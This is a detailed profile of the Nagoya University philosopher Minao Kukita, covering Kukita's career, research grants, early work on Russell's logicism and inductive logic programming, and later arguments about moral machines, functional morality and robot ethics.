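# Minao Kukita (久木田水生): from logic to robot ethics at Nagoya University

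## Education, posts and research grants

Minao Kukita (久木田水生) is a Japanese philosopher and an associate professor in the Department of Social Informatics at Nagoya University. Kukita trained at Kyoto University, began in logic and the philosophy of mathematics, and now writes mainly on the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence (AI).

Robot ethics is the study of the moral questions that arise when people build and use robots, such as who should answer for an accident with a driverless car, or whether an army may leave the decision to kill to a machine. Machine ethics, or artificial morality, is the attempt to build machines that make moral judgements and act on them. In *機械の中の道徳* ("Morality in the Machine", 2016), Kukita explains that researchers attempt this because a machine that acts largely on its own, in open surroundings and among people its makers know nothing about, has to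 avoid harming those people's feelings, health or property. ELSI, which appears in the titles of several of Kukita's later papers and study groups, stands for the ethical, legal and social issues that a technology raises.

KAKENHI are Japan's main competitive public research grants. A principal investigator leads each project and may bring in co-investigators, often from other universities. Much of what follows is based on KAKEN, the public database of these grants, and on Nagoya University's staff pages, though the two sources do not always match.

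### Kyoto degrees and part-time posts

Kukita entered Kyoto University's Faculty of Letters in April 1992 and earned a BA there in March 1997, an MA in March 1999 and a doctorate in letters in November 2005. These dates come from *KUKITA Minao*, a Nagoya University staff profile last updated on 24 October 2025. From January 2000 to March 2002, Kukita was a research fellow of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, the agency that runs the KAKENHI grants. Kukita's papers from that period deal with infinity, Georg Cantor and Bertrand Russell's logic.

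Eight years of part-time work followed, at six universities in the Kansai region around Osaka and Kyoto.

| Dates | University | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Apr 2006 – Mar 2011 | Ryukoku | Lecturer |
| Apr 2006 – Sep 2013 | Kobe | Lecturer |
| Apr 2009 – Mar 2010 | Kinki | Lecturer |
| Apr 2009 – Mar 2014 | Kyoto | Lecturer |
| Oct 2010 – Feb 2011 | Kyoto | Researcher |
| Apr 2011 – Feb 2012 | Kyoto | Researcher |
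| Apr 2011 – Mar 2014 | Kwansei Gakuin | Lecturer |
| Nov 2012 – Mar 2014 | Osaka | Researcher |

Many of these posts overlapped. Kukita held posts at four universities at once in the academic year 2009–10 and again from November 2012 to September 2013.

The two records differ on the Osaka job. Nagoya University lists Kukita as a part-time researcher (非常勤研究員) there, while Kukita's page in the KAKEN database lists a "specially appointed researcher" (特任研究員) post at the Graduate School of Human Sciences in 2013. Japanese universities use the second title for project staff, some of whom work part-time, so both records may well describe the same job.

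In these years Kukita also worked on SMART-GS, software for historians who study documents from images of the pages. A networked version lets several people transcribe a text together. Kukita presented SMART-GS with Susumu Hayashi, Makoto Ohura and Kenro Aihara at a digital humanities conference in September 2012, under a title that described it as software "for historians by historians". More presentations followed in 2013 and 2014, including one at a workshop on deciphering Telugu script and a poster at the Digital Humanities 2014 conference in Switzerland.

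It is hard to tell which post Kukita's work on SMART-GS belonged to, because neither Nagoya University nor KAKEN links it to a particular job. The earliest talk on the software that the university lists was in September 2012, when Kukita held only lectureships. The research job at Kyoto had ended that February, and the one at Osaka began in November. The work most likely came out of the Kyoto research posts, since Hayashi later ran a related KAKENHI project from Kyoto, but that is an inference from dates and places.

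### Nagoya

Kukita became an associate professor at Nagoya's Graduate School of Information Science in 2014, according to *KUKITA, Minao*, an older Nagoya University staff page. The appointment probably began in April. Kukita's posts at Kyoto, Kwansei Gakuin and Osaka all ran until the end of March, and Kukita joined the philosophical society for the Chubu region, where Nagoya lies, in April. The newer profile omits the appointment from its employment history but lists a part-time lectureship at Nagoya City University from April 2015.

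Kukita's affiliation in KAKEN changes in 2017 from the Graduate School of Information Science to the Graduate School of Informatics. This looks like a reorganisation of the school rather than a new job, because Kukita's rank stays the same and the affiliation of a Nagoya colleague, the philosopher of science Kazuhisa Todayama, changes in the same way at about the same time. KAKEN and the university profile both still listed Kukita as an associate professor in 2025.

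On the older staff page, Kukita says the research centres on how words get their meanings and describes three approaches to the question. The first uses formal logic to examine the structure of language. The second starts from what people achieve, or try to achieve, when they talk to each other. The third looks at the complex relations between people and the information technologies they use, among which Kukita counts language and grammar. The description ends with a study of the ethical implications of robotics, which Kukita was conducting with roboticists and ethicists. The latest paper on the page dates from December 2014, so this is how Kukita presented the work after the move to Nagoya, as a philosopher of language with a growing interest in robots.

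Kukita's teaching also included both technology and logic. A course from 2014 on living together with technology covered machine translation, driverless cars, drones, companion robots and military robots. Ten years later Kukita was teaching symbolic logic for the Open University of Japan.

### The two grants that Kukita led

KAKEN lists seventeen KAKENHI projects for Kukita, two of them as principal investigator. It dates grants by fiscal year, which runs from April to March, so a grant for 2016–2018 ended in March 2019.

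One of the two projects, *Updating the concept of morality based on science*, ran from 2016 to 2018 with a budget of ¥10.79 million, according to KAKEN. The co-investigators were Todayama and two other philosophers, Nobutsugu Kanzaki of Nanzan University and Yuko Murakami, who moved from Tohoku to Rikkyo University during the project. The project responded to recent findings about moral behaviour from several sciences and to engineers' attempts to build artificial moral agents. Kukita's team wanted a concept of morality that would fit those findings and a model of moral judgement and action that designers of such agents could use. The team also planned to examine whether scientists had interpreted their own facts soundly. It said it did not aim to reduce morality to science, and it wanted to establish how much science explains and what it leaves unexplained.

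According to KAKEN, in the first year the team read research on morality in psychology, anthropology and cognitive science; AI researchers' work on ethics; and traditional moral philosophy on morality. Kukita also ran a seminar series, "Morality mod Science", from December 2016 to October 2018.

By the end of the project, the researchers had come to doubt part of their own brief. According to them, philosophers have mostly put individual autonomy and reason at the centre of morality, while scientists have found that emotion, the body, society and surroundings also matter and work together with reason. Machine ethics had inherited the philosophers' view. In their final-year summary in KAKEN, the researchers reject the autonomous, rational individual as a suitable model and suggest thinking instead about something that spans people, society, environment and technology. This suggestion is far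 from a model an engineer could build from. Judging by the researchers' own summaries, the project therefore seems to have done better at its critical aim than at its constructive one.

The other grant was nearly four times as large, at ¥40.17 million, and ran from 2019 to 2022. According to KAKEN's *Literacy in a post-truth age*, Kukita and ten co-investigators wanted to find the causes, mechanisms and effects of harmful information on the internet. They also wanted to develop a new concept of information literacy to deal with it, supported by a theory from the philosophy of technology, and to find ways of improving people's literacy in this new sense. The team was much broader than the morality project's and included the computational social scientist Kazutoshi Sasahara, the social psychologist Minoru Karasawa, the legal scholar Shuya Hayashi and Hironobu Fujiwara of Kyoto University's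 medical school.

According to KAKEN, the work was divided into empirical research on why fake news spreads, normative research on institutions and ethics to counter it, and teaching for the public. It is less clear what the work achieved. The researchers' final summary begins "This year" and reads more like a report on the last twelve months than on all four years. It mentions public panels, tools for generating fake news, and the biological and social conditions of human communication, but few results. The list of publications doesn't help much either. Its 34 articles include work on online echo chambers and fact-checking, but also one on German public broadcasting and another on athletes' use of performance-enhancing drugs during the pandemic.

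### Grants under other leaders

Kukita has been a co-investigator on fifteen more projects. The subjects below are short descriptions, not official titles.

| Theme | Years | Leader and institution | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI | 2013–2015 | Kojiro Honda, Kanazawa Medical University | Robot ethics that answers to engineers' needs |
| | 2016–2019 | Nobutsugu Kanzaki, Nanzan | A Japanese ethics for a society that lives with robots |
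| | 2016–2019 | Kazuhisa Todayama, Nagoya | The "singularity" and human survival |
| Automated vehicles | 2016–2018 | Keita Sugihara, Nanzan | Technology assessment for self-driving cars |
| | 2020–2024 | Ayako Taniguchi, Tsukuba | Public acceptance of ordinary and automated cars |
| Military research | 2018–2022 | Yasuo Deguchi, Kyoto | The philosophy of military and dual-use research |
| | 2025–2027 | Hirotsugu Ohba, Rikkyo | Emerging dual-use technologies and citizens' judgements |
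| Information and research ethics | 2018–2020 | Takushi Otani, Kibi International | Ethics of research on the internet |
| | 2024–2026 | Takushi Otani, Kibi International | Information ethics that fosters freedom and tolerance |
| Engineering and technology | 2018–2020 | Kiyotaka Naoe, Tohoku | Japanese philosophy of technology |
| | 2023–2025 | Keita Sugihara, Nanzan | Engineering ethics and Latin American values |
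| Meaning in life | 2016–2018, 2020–2023, 2024–2026 | Nobuo Kurata, Hokkaido | Three projects in analytic philosophy |
| Historical documents | 2015–2017 | Susumu Hayashi, Kyoto | A web of old manuscripts |

Honda's project was small (¥4.81 million over three years), but it matters most for Kukita's later career. Kukita was still at Osaka when it began and had been organising a study group on the applied philosophy of robots since October 2011, so the grant supported an existing interest. Honda, Kukita and Kanzaki were the core members. In KAKEN's *Constructing a Robo-ethics According to Engineering Needs*, the team describes its main product as a forum where philosophers could talk with roboticists and AI researchers. The members also published a set of articles in Nanzan University's journal *Shakai to Rinri* ("Society and Ethics") and held a panel on robot ethics at the Society for Philosophy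 and Technology's 2013 conference in Lisbon, where Kukita asked how moral it is to let robots act morally. In July 2015 the grant paid for a symposium on technology and humanity at Nagoya, which Kukita hosted.

The same people kept working together. Kanzaki joined Kukita's morality project in 2016 and that year started a robot ethics project with Kukita as co-investigator. Shinpei Okamoto, who collaborated on Honda's project while a doctoral student at Hiroshima, later translated a book on machine ethics with Kukita.

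Deguchi's and Ohba's projects concern "dual use", meaning research or technology with both civilian and military applications. Sugihara's project concerns engineering ethics in Latin America, which researchers had not studied as they had the West, Asia and the Islamic world, even as Japanese companies expanded there. It draws on values in countries such as Chile and Mexico for a code of conduct and teaching materials. Hayashi links the manuscript project to SMART-GS. KAKEN's keywords for Kukita's joint work include crowd-sourced transcription and historical seismology, which fit only the manuscript project among the listed grants.

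Nagoya University's profile lists thirteen KAKENHI projects, while KAKEN lists seventeen. The profile's list omits the three projects that began in 2024 and 2025 and the post-truth grant, which the profile mentions only as a current research theme. The two records also differ on Taniguchi's project. The profile gives its end date as March 2023 and classes it as a grant for JSPS research fellows, while KAKEN gives its end date as fiscal 2024 and classes it as "challenging research". KAKEN is more reliable here because it is the grant programme's own database and the profile is evidently out of date.

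Nagoya University lists one funded project for Kukita outside KAKENHI, a joint study of how Europe and America were handling responsibility for AI. It ran from April 2016 to March 2017.

### Learned societies and public bodies

Kukita sat on the board of the Japan Association for the Contemporary and Applied Philosophy from June 2010 to May 2016 and again from June 2018, served as its secretary-general from 2015 to 2017, and chaired its editorial committee from autumn 2022 to September 2024. Kukita also became a director of the Philosophy of Science Society, Japan, in April 2022 and chaired the organising committee for its conference that year.

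The societies Kukita joined between 2000 and 2014 were all philosophical. Kukita then joined the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence in April 2016, the ethics committee of the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers in June 2020 and the editorial board of the Robotics Society of Japan in April 2021. From June 2023 to June 2025, Kukita also served on a committee on technology, society and ethics at the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers.

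Public bodies began to invite Kukita at about the same time. In November 2017 Kukita spoke at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, to a joint meeting of two subcommittees of its council on the "AI network society", about what the ethical problems of AI are. In February 2024 Kukita spoke to a group of chief engineers for dams and waterways in Toyama about what AI's failures show about its promise and problems. A month later Kukita gave an online talk on autonomous weapons and the changing nature of war to a study group at the National Diet Library, in the division that researches foreign affairs and defence for Japan's parliament. The talk was titled "Johnny Didn't Go to War", a play on the Japanese title of Dalton Trumbo's anti-war story *Johnny Got His Gun*.

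## Early work in logic and the first papers on robots

Kukita wrote their doctoral thesis on Bertrand Russell's logicism, the view that one can derive mathematics, or a large part of it, from logic. Gottlob Frege in Germany and Russell in England developed this view in the decades around 1900. Kukita thinks the usual verdict on Russell is wrong, namely that he, like Frege, hoped to make mathematics certain by resting it on logic, and failed.

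### Russell's logicism without foundations

Kukita makes the case in *ラッセルの論理主義における非基礎付け主義* ("Non-foundationalism in Russell's Logicism", 2006), a paper that grew out of suggestions from the thesis examiners. One of them was Yasuo Deguchi, who later led the grant project on military research that Kukita joined. The paper splits logicism into two theses:

- L1: the concepts of logic are enough to define every concept of mathematics (or at least of arithmetic).
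- L2: every theorem of mathematics follows by logical inference from the axioms of logic.

Readers usually take L2 to guarantee that mathematics is certain, since if logic is beyond doubt and mathematics follows from it, mathematics is beyond doubt too. But Russell then found a paradox in the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is. The contradiction came from principles that had looked undeniable, and according to Kukita, Russell concluded that any principle could be false, however obvious it seemed. Russell also found that he could not derive all of mathematics from a paradox-free logic without adding axioms that Kukita calls "far from logically true" in his English abstract, including the axiom of reducibility.

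So Russell justified logical principles by their consequences. Kukita relies on a 1907 lecture in which Russell treats accepted theorems much as a physicist treats observations. The logician works back from the theorems to a principle, and may accept it if they follow from it, if nobody knows a better way to derive them, and if nothing probably false also follows. Even then, the principle may turn out to be wrong. A passage from the first edition of *Principia Mathematica*, which Russell wrote with Alfred North Whitehead, strongly supports Kukita's reading. In it, they list the same conditions and describe the reasons for accepting an axiom as mainly inductive. Russell quotes the passage in *My Philosophical Development* (1959).

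It is harder to say what remains of logicism. If theorems justify axioms, Russell sounds like W. V. O. Quine, who thought that the whole body of mathematics supports its parts. He also sounds like Ernst Zermelo, who wrote axioms for set theory and defended one of them, the axiom of choice, with almost the same argument that Russell used for reducibility. Kukita answers that Russell gave up L2 but kept L1. Russell still had firm views on what logic must be like, and he wanted to show what numbers and sets are by analysing them in logical terms. On this view, logic explains mathematics without proving it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos had said that Russell refused to draw this conclusion. Kukita replies that Russell did draw it, but excuses Lakatos because the relevant papers were almost impossible to get when Lakatos was writing.

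Russell's views on logic led him to the ramified theory of types, which sorts predicates by type and by order. "x is blue" and "F is a colour" differ in type because the first applies to things and the second to properties. "x is the same colour as the sky" also applies to things, but it means that x and the sky share some property F that is a colour. Russell gave it a higher order than "x is blue" because it refers to a whole range of properties. The orders prevent anyone from defining a thing by reference to a totality that includes it.

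Kukita doesn't think the result is coherent. Russell was a constructivist about logic, for whom concepts exist only once someone has defined them, but he wanted to recover a mathematics whose practitioners treated sets as existing independently of definitions. The axiom of reducibility gave him that mathematics but, in Kukita's view, ruined the system he had carefully constructed. Kukita defends him by pointing to later researchers, who mostly accept rival systems and study how they relate, as Russell did when he showed which axioms would make his theory equivalent to set theory. But Kukita concedes that logicism itself is incompatible with this tolerance, so the defence supports Russell's technical work more than his philosophy.

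### Induction, axioms and if-thenism

In 2007 Kukita returned to logicism with a paper on Frege that used the derivation of mathematical induction as its example. Induction is the rule that if 0 has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then all natural numbers have it. Frege derived this rule from a definition, though it looks like a special law about numbers. He defined a natural number as anything that has every property that belongs to 0 and always passes from one thing to the next. So if P is such a property, every natural number has P by definition.

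This is a good example of logic explaining mathematics, because induction no longer has to be assumed. Russell had such trouble because Frege's definition refers to every property, including that of being a natural number, and so is circular in a way that Russell's orders forbid. In the Russell paper, Kukita cites Charles Parsons, who argues that this circularity is essential to the concept of natural number.

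By 2011 Kukita was working on the question of what mathematical statements mean. Verificationists hold that understanding a statement means knowing what would verify it, which in mathematics is a proof. Mathematicians don't prove their axioms, so on this view it is unclear how axioms can mean anything. Kukita gave a talk on this problem in January 2011 and published a paper in June on the roles of axioms, proofs and theorems from a verificationist point of view.

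One solution is if-thenism, the view that a mathematical theorem is only the claim that a result follows if certain axioms hold. The axioms are then suppositions, so nobody has to verify them. Kukita had already found this attitude in Russell, who, on Kukita's reading, never says that his axioms are true, only what follows if they are.

Take "2 + 2 = 4". Write s(n) for the number after n, so that 2 is s(1) and 1 is s(0). Two of the axioms say how to add: n + 0 = n, and n + s(m) = s(n + m). Then

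2 + 2 = 2 + s(1) = s(2 + 1) = s(2 + s(0)) = s(s(2 + 0)) = s(s(2)) = 4.

An if-thenist takes the theorem to be the whole conditional "if 0, s and + obey these axioms, then 2 + 2 = 4". A person can assert this conditional without believing that numbers exist.

The standard objection to if-thenism is that in classical logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Arithmetic requires infinitely many objects. If there aren't that many, nothing satisfies the axioms, and "if the axioms hold, then 2 + 2 = 5" is true. An intuitionist accepts a conditional only if there is a method for turning any proof of A into a proof of B, and a shortage of objects doesn't supply one. This may be why Kukita chose an intuitionistic version of if-thenism for a talk in Taiwan in September 2012. In April 2015, a year after the move to Nagoya, Kukita gave another talk, "In Defence of If-thenism". Nagoya University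 lists no paper by Kukita on the subject, so Kukita seems to have presented the defence only in talks.

Kukita also worked on words for things that don't exist. In *ラッセルの記述の理論とタイプ理論の関係について* ("On the Relation between Russell's Theory of Descriptions and Type Theory", 2005), Kukita traces both theories to one principle: every part of a meaningful proposition has some real object as its meaning. "The present king of France is bald" seems to break the principle, so Russell analysed it as a claim that exactly one thing is king of France and that this thing is bald. The analysed sentence no longer contains the phrase "the present king of France", so it can be meaningful even though there is no such king. Graham Priest takes the opposite approach in *Towards Non-Being*. He accepts that people can think about and fear things that do not exist, and works out a logic for such talk. Kukita and Naoya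 Fujikawa published a Japanese translation of the book, with a commentary, in June 2011.

### Programs that learn rules

Kukita's logic papers also discuss machines. *帰納論理プログラミング* ("Inductive Logic Programming", 2006) introduces philosophers to a machine-learning method that derives logical rules from examples and background knowledge. From "John is a parent of Bob" and the rule "if Y is a parent of X, then X is a child of Y", a program can deduce that Bob is John's child. An inductive program works in reverse, starting with the two facts about John and Bob and searching for the rule.

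There are usually infinitely many candidate rules, and Kukita uses family relationships to show how they can go wrong. John is a parent of Bob and Beth, and Paul is a parent of Mike and Jane. The data also include four facts about siblings: Bob is Beth's sibling, Beth is Bob's, and the same holds for Mike and Jane. The rule that Bob is Beth's sibling if someone is a parent of both explains only one of these facts. A more general rule, that any X is a sibling of any Y if they share a parent, explains all four but also makes Bob his own sibling. (Requiring X and Y to be different people would fix this.) A working system therefore needs a way to score rules and a strategy for searching through them. A program that follows one line of hypotheses to the end may never stop, while one that develops all of them side by side uses a lot of memory.

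Kukita reported in 2006 that such programs had already made scientific discoveries. One of them, Golem, had found a rule for predicting part of a protein's structure from its sequence of amino acids. The philosopher Donald Gillies drew on results like this to propose that logic consists of inference plus control, where control covers the search and the scoring, and that one can judge a logical system only by how well it works in practice. Logic would then no longer be a priori (knowable without experience). Kukita calls this rather radical but finds it interesting because it rests on actual scientific results.

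The argument seems right about control, since researchers have to try a search strategy to find out whether it suits protein chemistry. It is much less convincing about inference. Resolution, the deductive rule behind these programs, never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and a mathematical theorem guarantees that it will expose any inconsistent set of statements in a finite number of steps. No failure in chemistry could change either fact. Still, the paper belongs with the one on Russell from the same year, since Russell and Gillies both judge logic by its results.

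In September 2006, Kukita also published an essay on Charles Sanders Peirce and AI. Peirce, an American logician, gave the name "abduction" to reasoning from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. These programs do something close to that.

### From Asimov to artificial morality

Kukita's first paper on robots, *フィクションの中のロボット* ("Robots in Fiction"), is dated December 2005, a month after the doctorate. Its subtitle pairs the three laws of robotics with the dilemma of the "whydunit", a detective story in which the puzzle is the motive. Isaac Asimov's laws forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them and to protect itself, with earlier laws taking precedence. Many of his stories are whydunits of a sort, in which the reader knows the laws and what the robot did, and has to work out how one led to the other.

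In the paper on inductive logic programming, Kukita again draws on Asimov, borrowing his phrase "Frankenstein complex" for the fear of thinking machines. Kukita writes that people with this fear tend to argue that a computer can only follow explicit instructions, and replies that a program that extracts its own rules from experience does more than that.

Kukita was more sceptical about robot morality. In ロボット倫理学の可能性 ("The Possibility of Robot Ethics", 2008), they discussed military robots and software that invades people's privacy, and denied that robots are moral agents. Kukita thought at the time that a robot autonomous enough to make moral judgements might be possible in theory but was unlikely in practice. Five years later Shinpei Okamoto, writing on robot ethics in Japan, still described it as a field taking shape.

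A year after that paper, Kukita suggested a use for artificial agents that did not require them to be moral. *総合倫理学（synthetic ethics）に向けて* ("Towards Synthetic Ethics", 2009) borrows a method from psychology and the study of animal behaviour, in which a researcher builds artificial agents, puts them in an artificial environment and watches what they do, instead of analysing real animals. Kukita wanted to apply this method to metaethics, the study of what morality is, using Luciano Floridi's information ethics. One could ask, for instance, which features of an environment encourage a given kind of moral behaviour, or which tempt agents to behave badly.

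Kukita grants that the agents' "ethical" acts may lack free choice, intention or any forecast of the consequences, which limits what the models can show. A simulation in which agents start to cooperate shows one set of conditions sufficient for cooperation, but people may cooperate for other reasons. The method is better suited to explaining behaviour than to deciding what anyone ought to do.

### What Kukita expected of AI in 2013

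*人工知能、ロボット、知性* ("Artificial Intelligence, Robots, Intelligence", 2013) is a history of AI and of its effect on philosophers' ideas about the mind. Kukita writes that practical AI had become commonplace and was improving daily, but AI meant to match or surpass human intelligence had not come much closer to what its pioneers had expected.

The paper contrasts "logical AI", which manipulates symbols by explicit rules, with three alternatives. Neural networks learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Genetic algorithms produce solutions by mutation and selection. Situated robots, such as those of Rodney Brooks, react directly to their surroundings without building a model of them. Kukita thought each could do something logical AI could not, such as recognise patterns or move around a room, but considered all three hopeless at mathematics and logical inference. Kukita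 wrote that their chance of learning even simple addition was as close to zero as could be, and asked how a robot that crawls about like an insect could ever come to prove advanced theorems.

This soon proved wrong for neural networks. In 2014 Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever trained one to add nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, both built on neural networks, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Kukita had noted in the same paper that Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of AI, was mistaken when he declared that machines would never beat experts at chess.

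Kukita's proposed solution has held up better than the forecast. He drew it from Andy Clark's extended mind hypothesis, which holds that people think with a system that includes the brain, the body and tools such as pen and paper. Brains are good at recognising patterns and poor at long chains of reasoning, so people write things down. Today's language models do something similar when they write out intermediate steps, run code or send a proof to a checking program. Kukita also described Google's search engine and its users together as a fusion of artificial and natural intelligence that drew new knowledge from what millions of people wrote and did online. Language models, which learn from large amounts of human writing, fit that description at least as well.

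### Did Kukita move from logic to ethics?

Kukita's published work shifted gradually from logic to robot ethics. Nagoya University lists fourteen papers from 2000 to 2011. Going by their subjects, eight are on logic, mathematics or formal semantics and six are on machines, and the two kinds alternate from December 2005. None of the later papers on the list appears to be about formal logic or the philosophy of mathematics. Kukita kept speaking on these subjects, though, and gave a talk on category theory and the "non-foundation" of mathematics at Kyoto University as late as March 2019.

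The best link between the two halves is symbol grounding, the problem of how the symbols a machine handles can have meaning for the machine itself. The problem arises directly from formal logic. A calculation follows rules that apply to the shapes of symbols, so the person or machine doing it doesn't need to know what the symbols stand for. In the 2006 paper on inductive logic programming, Kukita gives the example of an abacus, which produces the right answer even for someone who doesn't know what the procedure means. John Searle used the same point against AI in 1980. He imagined a system that gives suitable replies in Chinese by following rules for the characters, and argued that it would understand nothing. Stevan Harnad suggested in 1990 that a neural network might ground its symbols by forming concepts from experience.

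In October 2008, two months before the paper on robot ethics, Kukita gave a talk on symbol grounding and Ruth Millikan's theory of meaning. Millikan explains meaning by function and history. A bee's dance is about the location of nectar because earlier dances helped bees to survive by leading them to it. If she is right, a machine that gives good answers would still need the right kind of history, perhaps one of training or selection, for its symbols to have meaning. In a talk in Singapore in February 2014, Kukita was still asking whether the symbol grounding problem had been solved, and by then had extended it to moral values.

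On the older Nagoya University staff page, Kukita put the question of how words get their meanings at the centre of their research. This question covers Russell's principle about propositions, the puzzle about axioms, and symbol grounding. It has much less to do with military robots or privacy, and Kukita listed the ethics of information technology as a separate interest on the same page.

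## Arguments about moral machines and robot weapons

"Can Robots Understand Values?", a paper published in February 2014, applies the symbol grounding problem to ethics. It introduces what Kukita calls ethical symbol grounding, the problem of how words such as "dignity" could mean anything to a machine that uses them. Much of Kukita's later case against moral machines starts from this problem.

### Can a machine grasp values?

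When Kukita began writing on the subject, most people who wanted to build moral machines gave them rules. Kukita's main example is a system by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. It deals with whether a care worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

The Andersons scored each option on three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a deadly infection, out of an irrational fear of medicine. Accepting the refusal scores very badly on harm and benefit, and only slightly well on autonomy, because fear drove the choice. Ethicists said the worker should try again to persuade the patient. The program used inductive logic programming to derive a general rule from a handful of such verdicts. Under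 this rule, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either harm the patient or deprive them of a large benefit.

In *機械の中の道徳*, Kukita describes this as stating the rules that people follow and then having a machine carry them out. Kukita thinks logic was the natural tool because Western philosophers had stressed reason. The conference paper *Can or Should AI Be Moral?* (2015) gives another example, Selmer Bringsjord's proposal to use a logic of obligation. Bringsjord, an AI researcher, began a project on moral robots in 2014 with money from the US Navy.

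The Andersons' program found its own rule, so it is a little unfair to say that it only followed one. But people had to do the scoring, which included deciding that a frightened patient's refusal was less than fully autonomous. The program had no way of making that judgment, which is arguably the hardest part of the problem.

Kukita's evidence against the rule-following view comes from psychology and neuroscience. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio described a patient who found everyday decisions difficult after an operation on a brain tumour. The patient's memory and reasoning were intact, but he could no longer feel emotions. Kukita infers that emotion probably matters for moral decisions too. Kukita also cites Paul Zak's work on oxytocin, a hormone Zak links to trust and generosity. In Zak's experiment, one player sent money to another, who received three times the amount and could give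 some back. Recipients often had raised oxytocin, and their levels correlated with their willingness to repay. This evidence is weaker, and Kukita later added a note that the hormone's effects were uncertain and that newer results contradicted some earlier ones.

Someone could accept all of this and still build a moral machine. Damasio's patient shows that people need emotions to decide well, but a machine might decide well some other way, since, as Kukita says in the same essay, AI research revealed many ways to produce intelligence. Kukita partly concedes the point, writing that builders may ignore the science of morality as long as they have purely practical aims in limited situations, but that they need it if they hope to learn something about human morality.

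Kukita argued in 2015 that being moral requires understanding what things are worth to another person, and caring about it. A moral machine's symbols would therefore have to connect with human values. This is much harder than connecting the word "apple" with apples, because people can't say exactly what "happiness" or "dignity" refers to. Kukita borrowed a claim that Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores made about AI in 1986, and concluded that a machine's moral words could have meaning only if it lived among people and shared their fate.

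I expect an opponent today to use the point about dignity to argue the opposite. If no object fixes the word's meaning, perhaps its meaning comes from how people use it and argue over it, and a language model has read an enormous amount of that. On this view, text is a better source for "dignity" than for "apple", because text can only describe an apple's taste and weight. The requirement of a shared fate is harder to answer. A model that gives terrible advice about a dying parent loses nothing by it, but it is less clear why that should deprive its words of meaning rather than make it a poor adviser.

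Developers have also largely abandoned the hand-built logic that Kukita criticised, and now shape a system's conduct mostly by training. Anthropic (January 2026), in "Claude's new constitution", replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why its Claude models should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. It uses the document in training. Kukita's objection to hand-built logic therefore has little bearing on the leading systems, but Kukita said in 2015 that some of the criticism also applied to neural networks and to systems that draw on data from the web. Giving AI systems the authority to make moral judgements would change moral life dramatically, whatever the method used to build them.

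### Is it enough to seem moral?

A machine has functional morality if its behaviour meets moral standards well enough for practical use, whether or not it is a moral agent in the human sense. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen defend this idea in *Moral Machines* (2009). They argue that machines already affect people's welfare without anyone supervising each step. Full morality is currently impossible because nobody knows how to give machines consciousness or a will, but a machine that responds to some morally relevant facts is better than one that responds to none. Allen and two colleagues had earlier proposed a "moral Turing test", which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its moral behaviour from a person's.

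The case relies on an analogy with AI. A chess program can win without understanding chess, and nobody objects to that. In the 2015 paper "Differences between Artificial Intelligence and Artificial Morality", Kukita argues that the analogy fails. According to the abstract on Nagoya University's profile, using AI for practical purposes generally raises no moral question, but using artificial morality can be morally questionable in some situations.

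The conference paper of the same year gives two reasons. One is that in ethics it matters who acts as well as what they do. People don't judge young children or patients with dementia the way they judge other people, because they can't answer for their actions. Someone has to be able to answer for an act with grave consequences, and when a robot acts, it is unclear who that is. So handing such an act to a robot is irresponsible, even if the robot does the right thing.

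The other reason concerns authenticity. The psychologist Sherry Turkle criticises Paro, a robot seal used in therapy, because it makes people feel that their affection is returned when it isn't. Kukita thinks a merely functional morality would do similar damage if people came to accept it in place of real morality.

The argument about responsibility seems right about handing decisions to machines, but it doesn't count against all moral software. If a hospital is going to use a robot to carry medicines anyway, programming it to notice a patient in distress and call a nurse takes away nobody's responsibility. Kukita's argument is strongest where people let a machine decide something because it supposedly has morals. The claim in Kukita's abstract is limited to "some situations", so Kukita may well agree.

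Kukita and Wallach both spoke at a Nagoya University workshop in July 2015. Kukita's talk, on emotions and ethical symbol grounding, came directly before Wallach's, on keeping new technologies under control. In December 2018, Kukita and Shinpei Okamoto published their Japanese translation of *Moral Machines*.

Okamoto is more favourable to the project than Kukita. In "Clockwork Courage", a defence of virtuous robots in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Philosophy* (2023), edited by Masahiro Morioka, Okamoto says that robots don't have to think, feel and judge as people do, but they need internal limits that take account of the people they affect. Otherwise, if a robot hurts someone, people will blame the use of the robot, whoever was responsible. Both Okamoto and Kukita doubt the moral Turing test. Kukita says it can't measure morality at all, while Okamoto says that behaving like a person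 is the wrong standard, because people may accept an action from a person but not from a robot.

By 2017 Kukita seems to have been less interested in who is to blame. Nagoya University lists a talk from that year called "When HAL kills, stop asking who is to blame", apparently a retort to Daniel Dennett's essay "When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?". Two years later, the final report of Kukita's morality project, in KAKEN, went beyond criticising particular methods and described a difficulty with framing the problem as one of "making ethical machines" at all.

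### The textbook and "Wheat and Pepper"

Kukita's best-known student introduction to the field is *ロボットからの倫理学入門* ("An Introduction to Ethics from Robots"), a February 2017 book co-written with Nobutsugu Kanzaki and Taku Sasaki. According to Nagoya University, Kukita wrote the introduction and chapters 1, 5 and 7.

Gengen Kusano, a science fiction writer then at Hokkaido University, reviewed the book that November. The book is half theory and half practice. Chapter 1 holds that to act morally, a robot must be an agent and not merely follow rules. The next three chapters cover the main moral theories, whether robots can be responsible, and whether people can owe them anything. The practical chapters deal with social robots, privacy, autonomous weapons and work.

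Chapter 5 defends social robots against the kind of criticism that Kukita had taken from Turkle in 2015. It argues that most people who play with a robot dog know that it's a game, as they do with a stuffed toy, so the makers are not deceiving them. Even if some people believe the illusion, a utilitarian will approve as long as they enjoy it. The chapter concludes that such robots are no more wrong in themselves than theme parks or Santa Claus, though they may be objectionable in particular cases.

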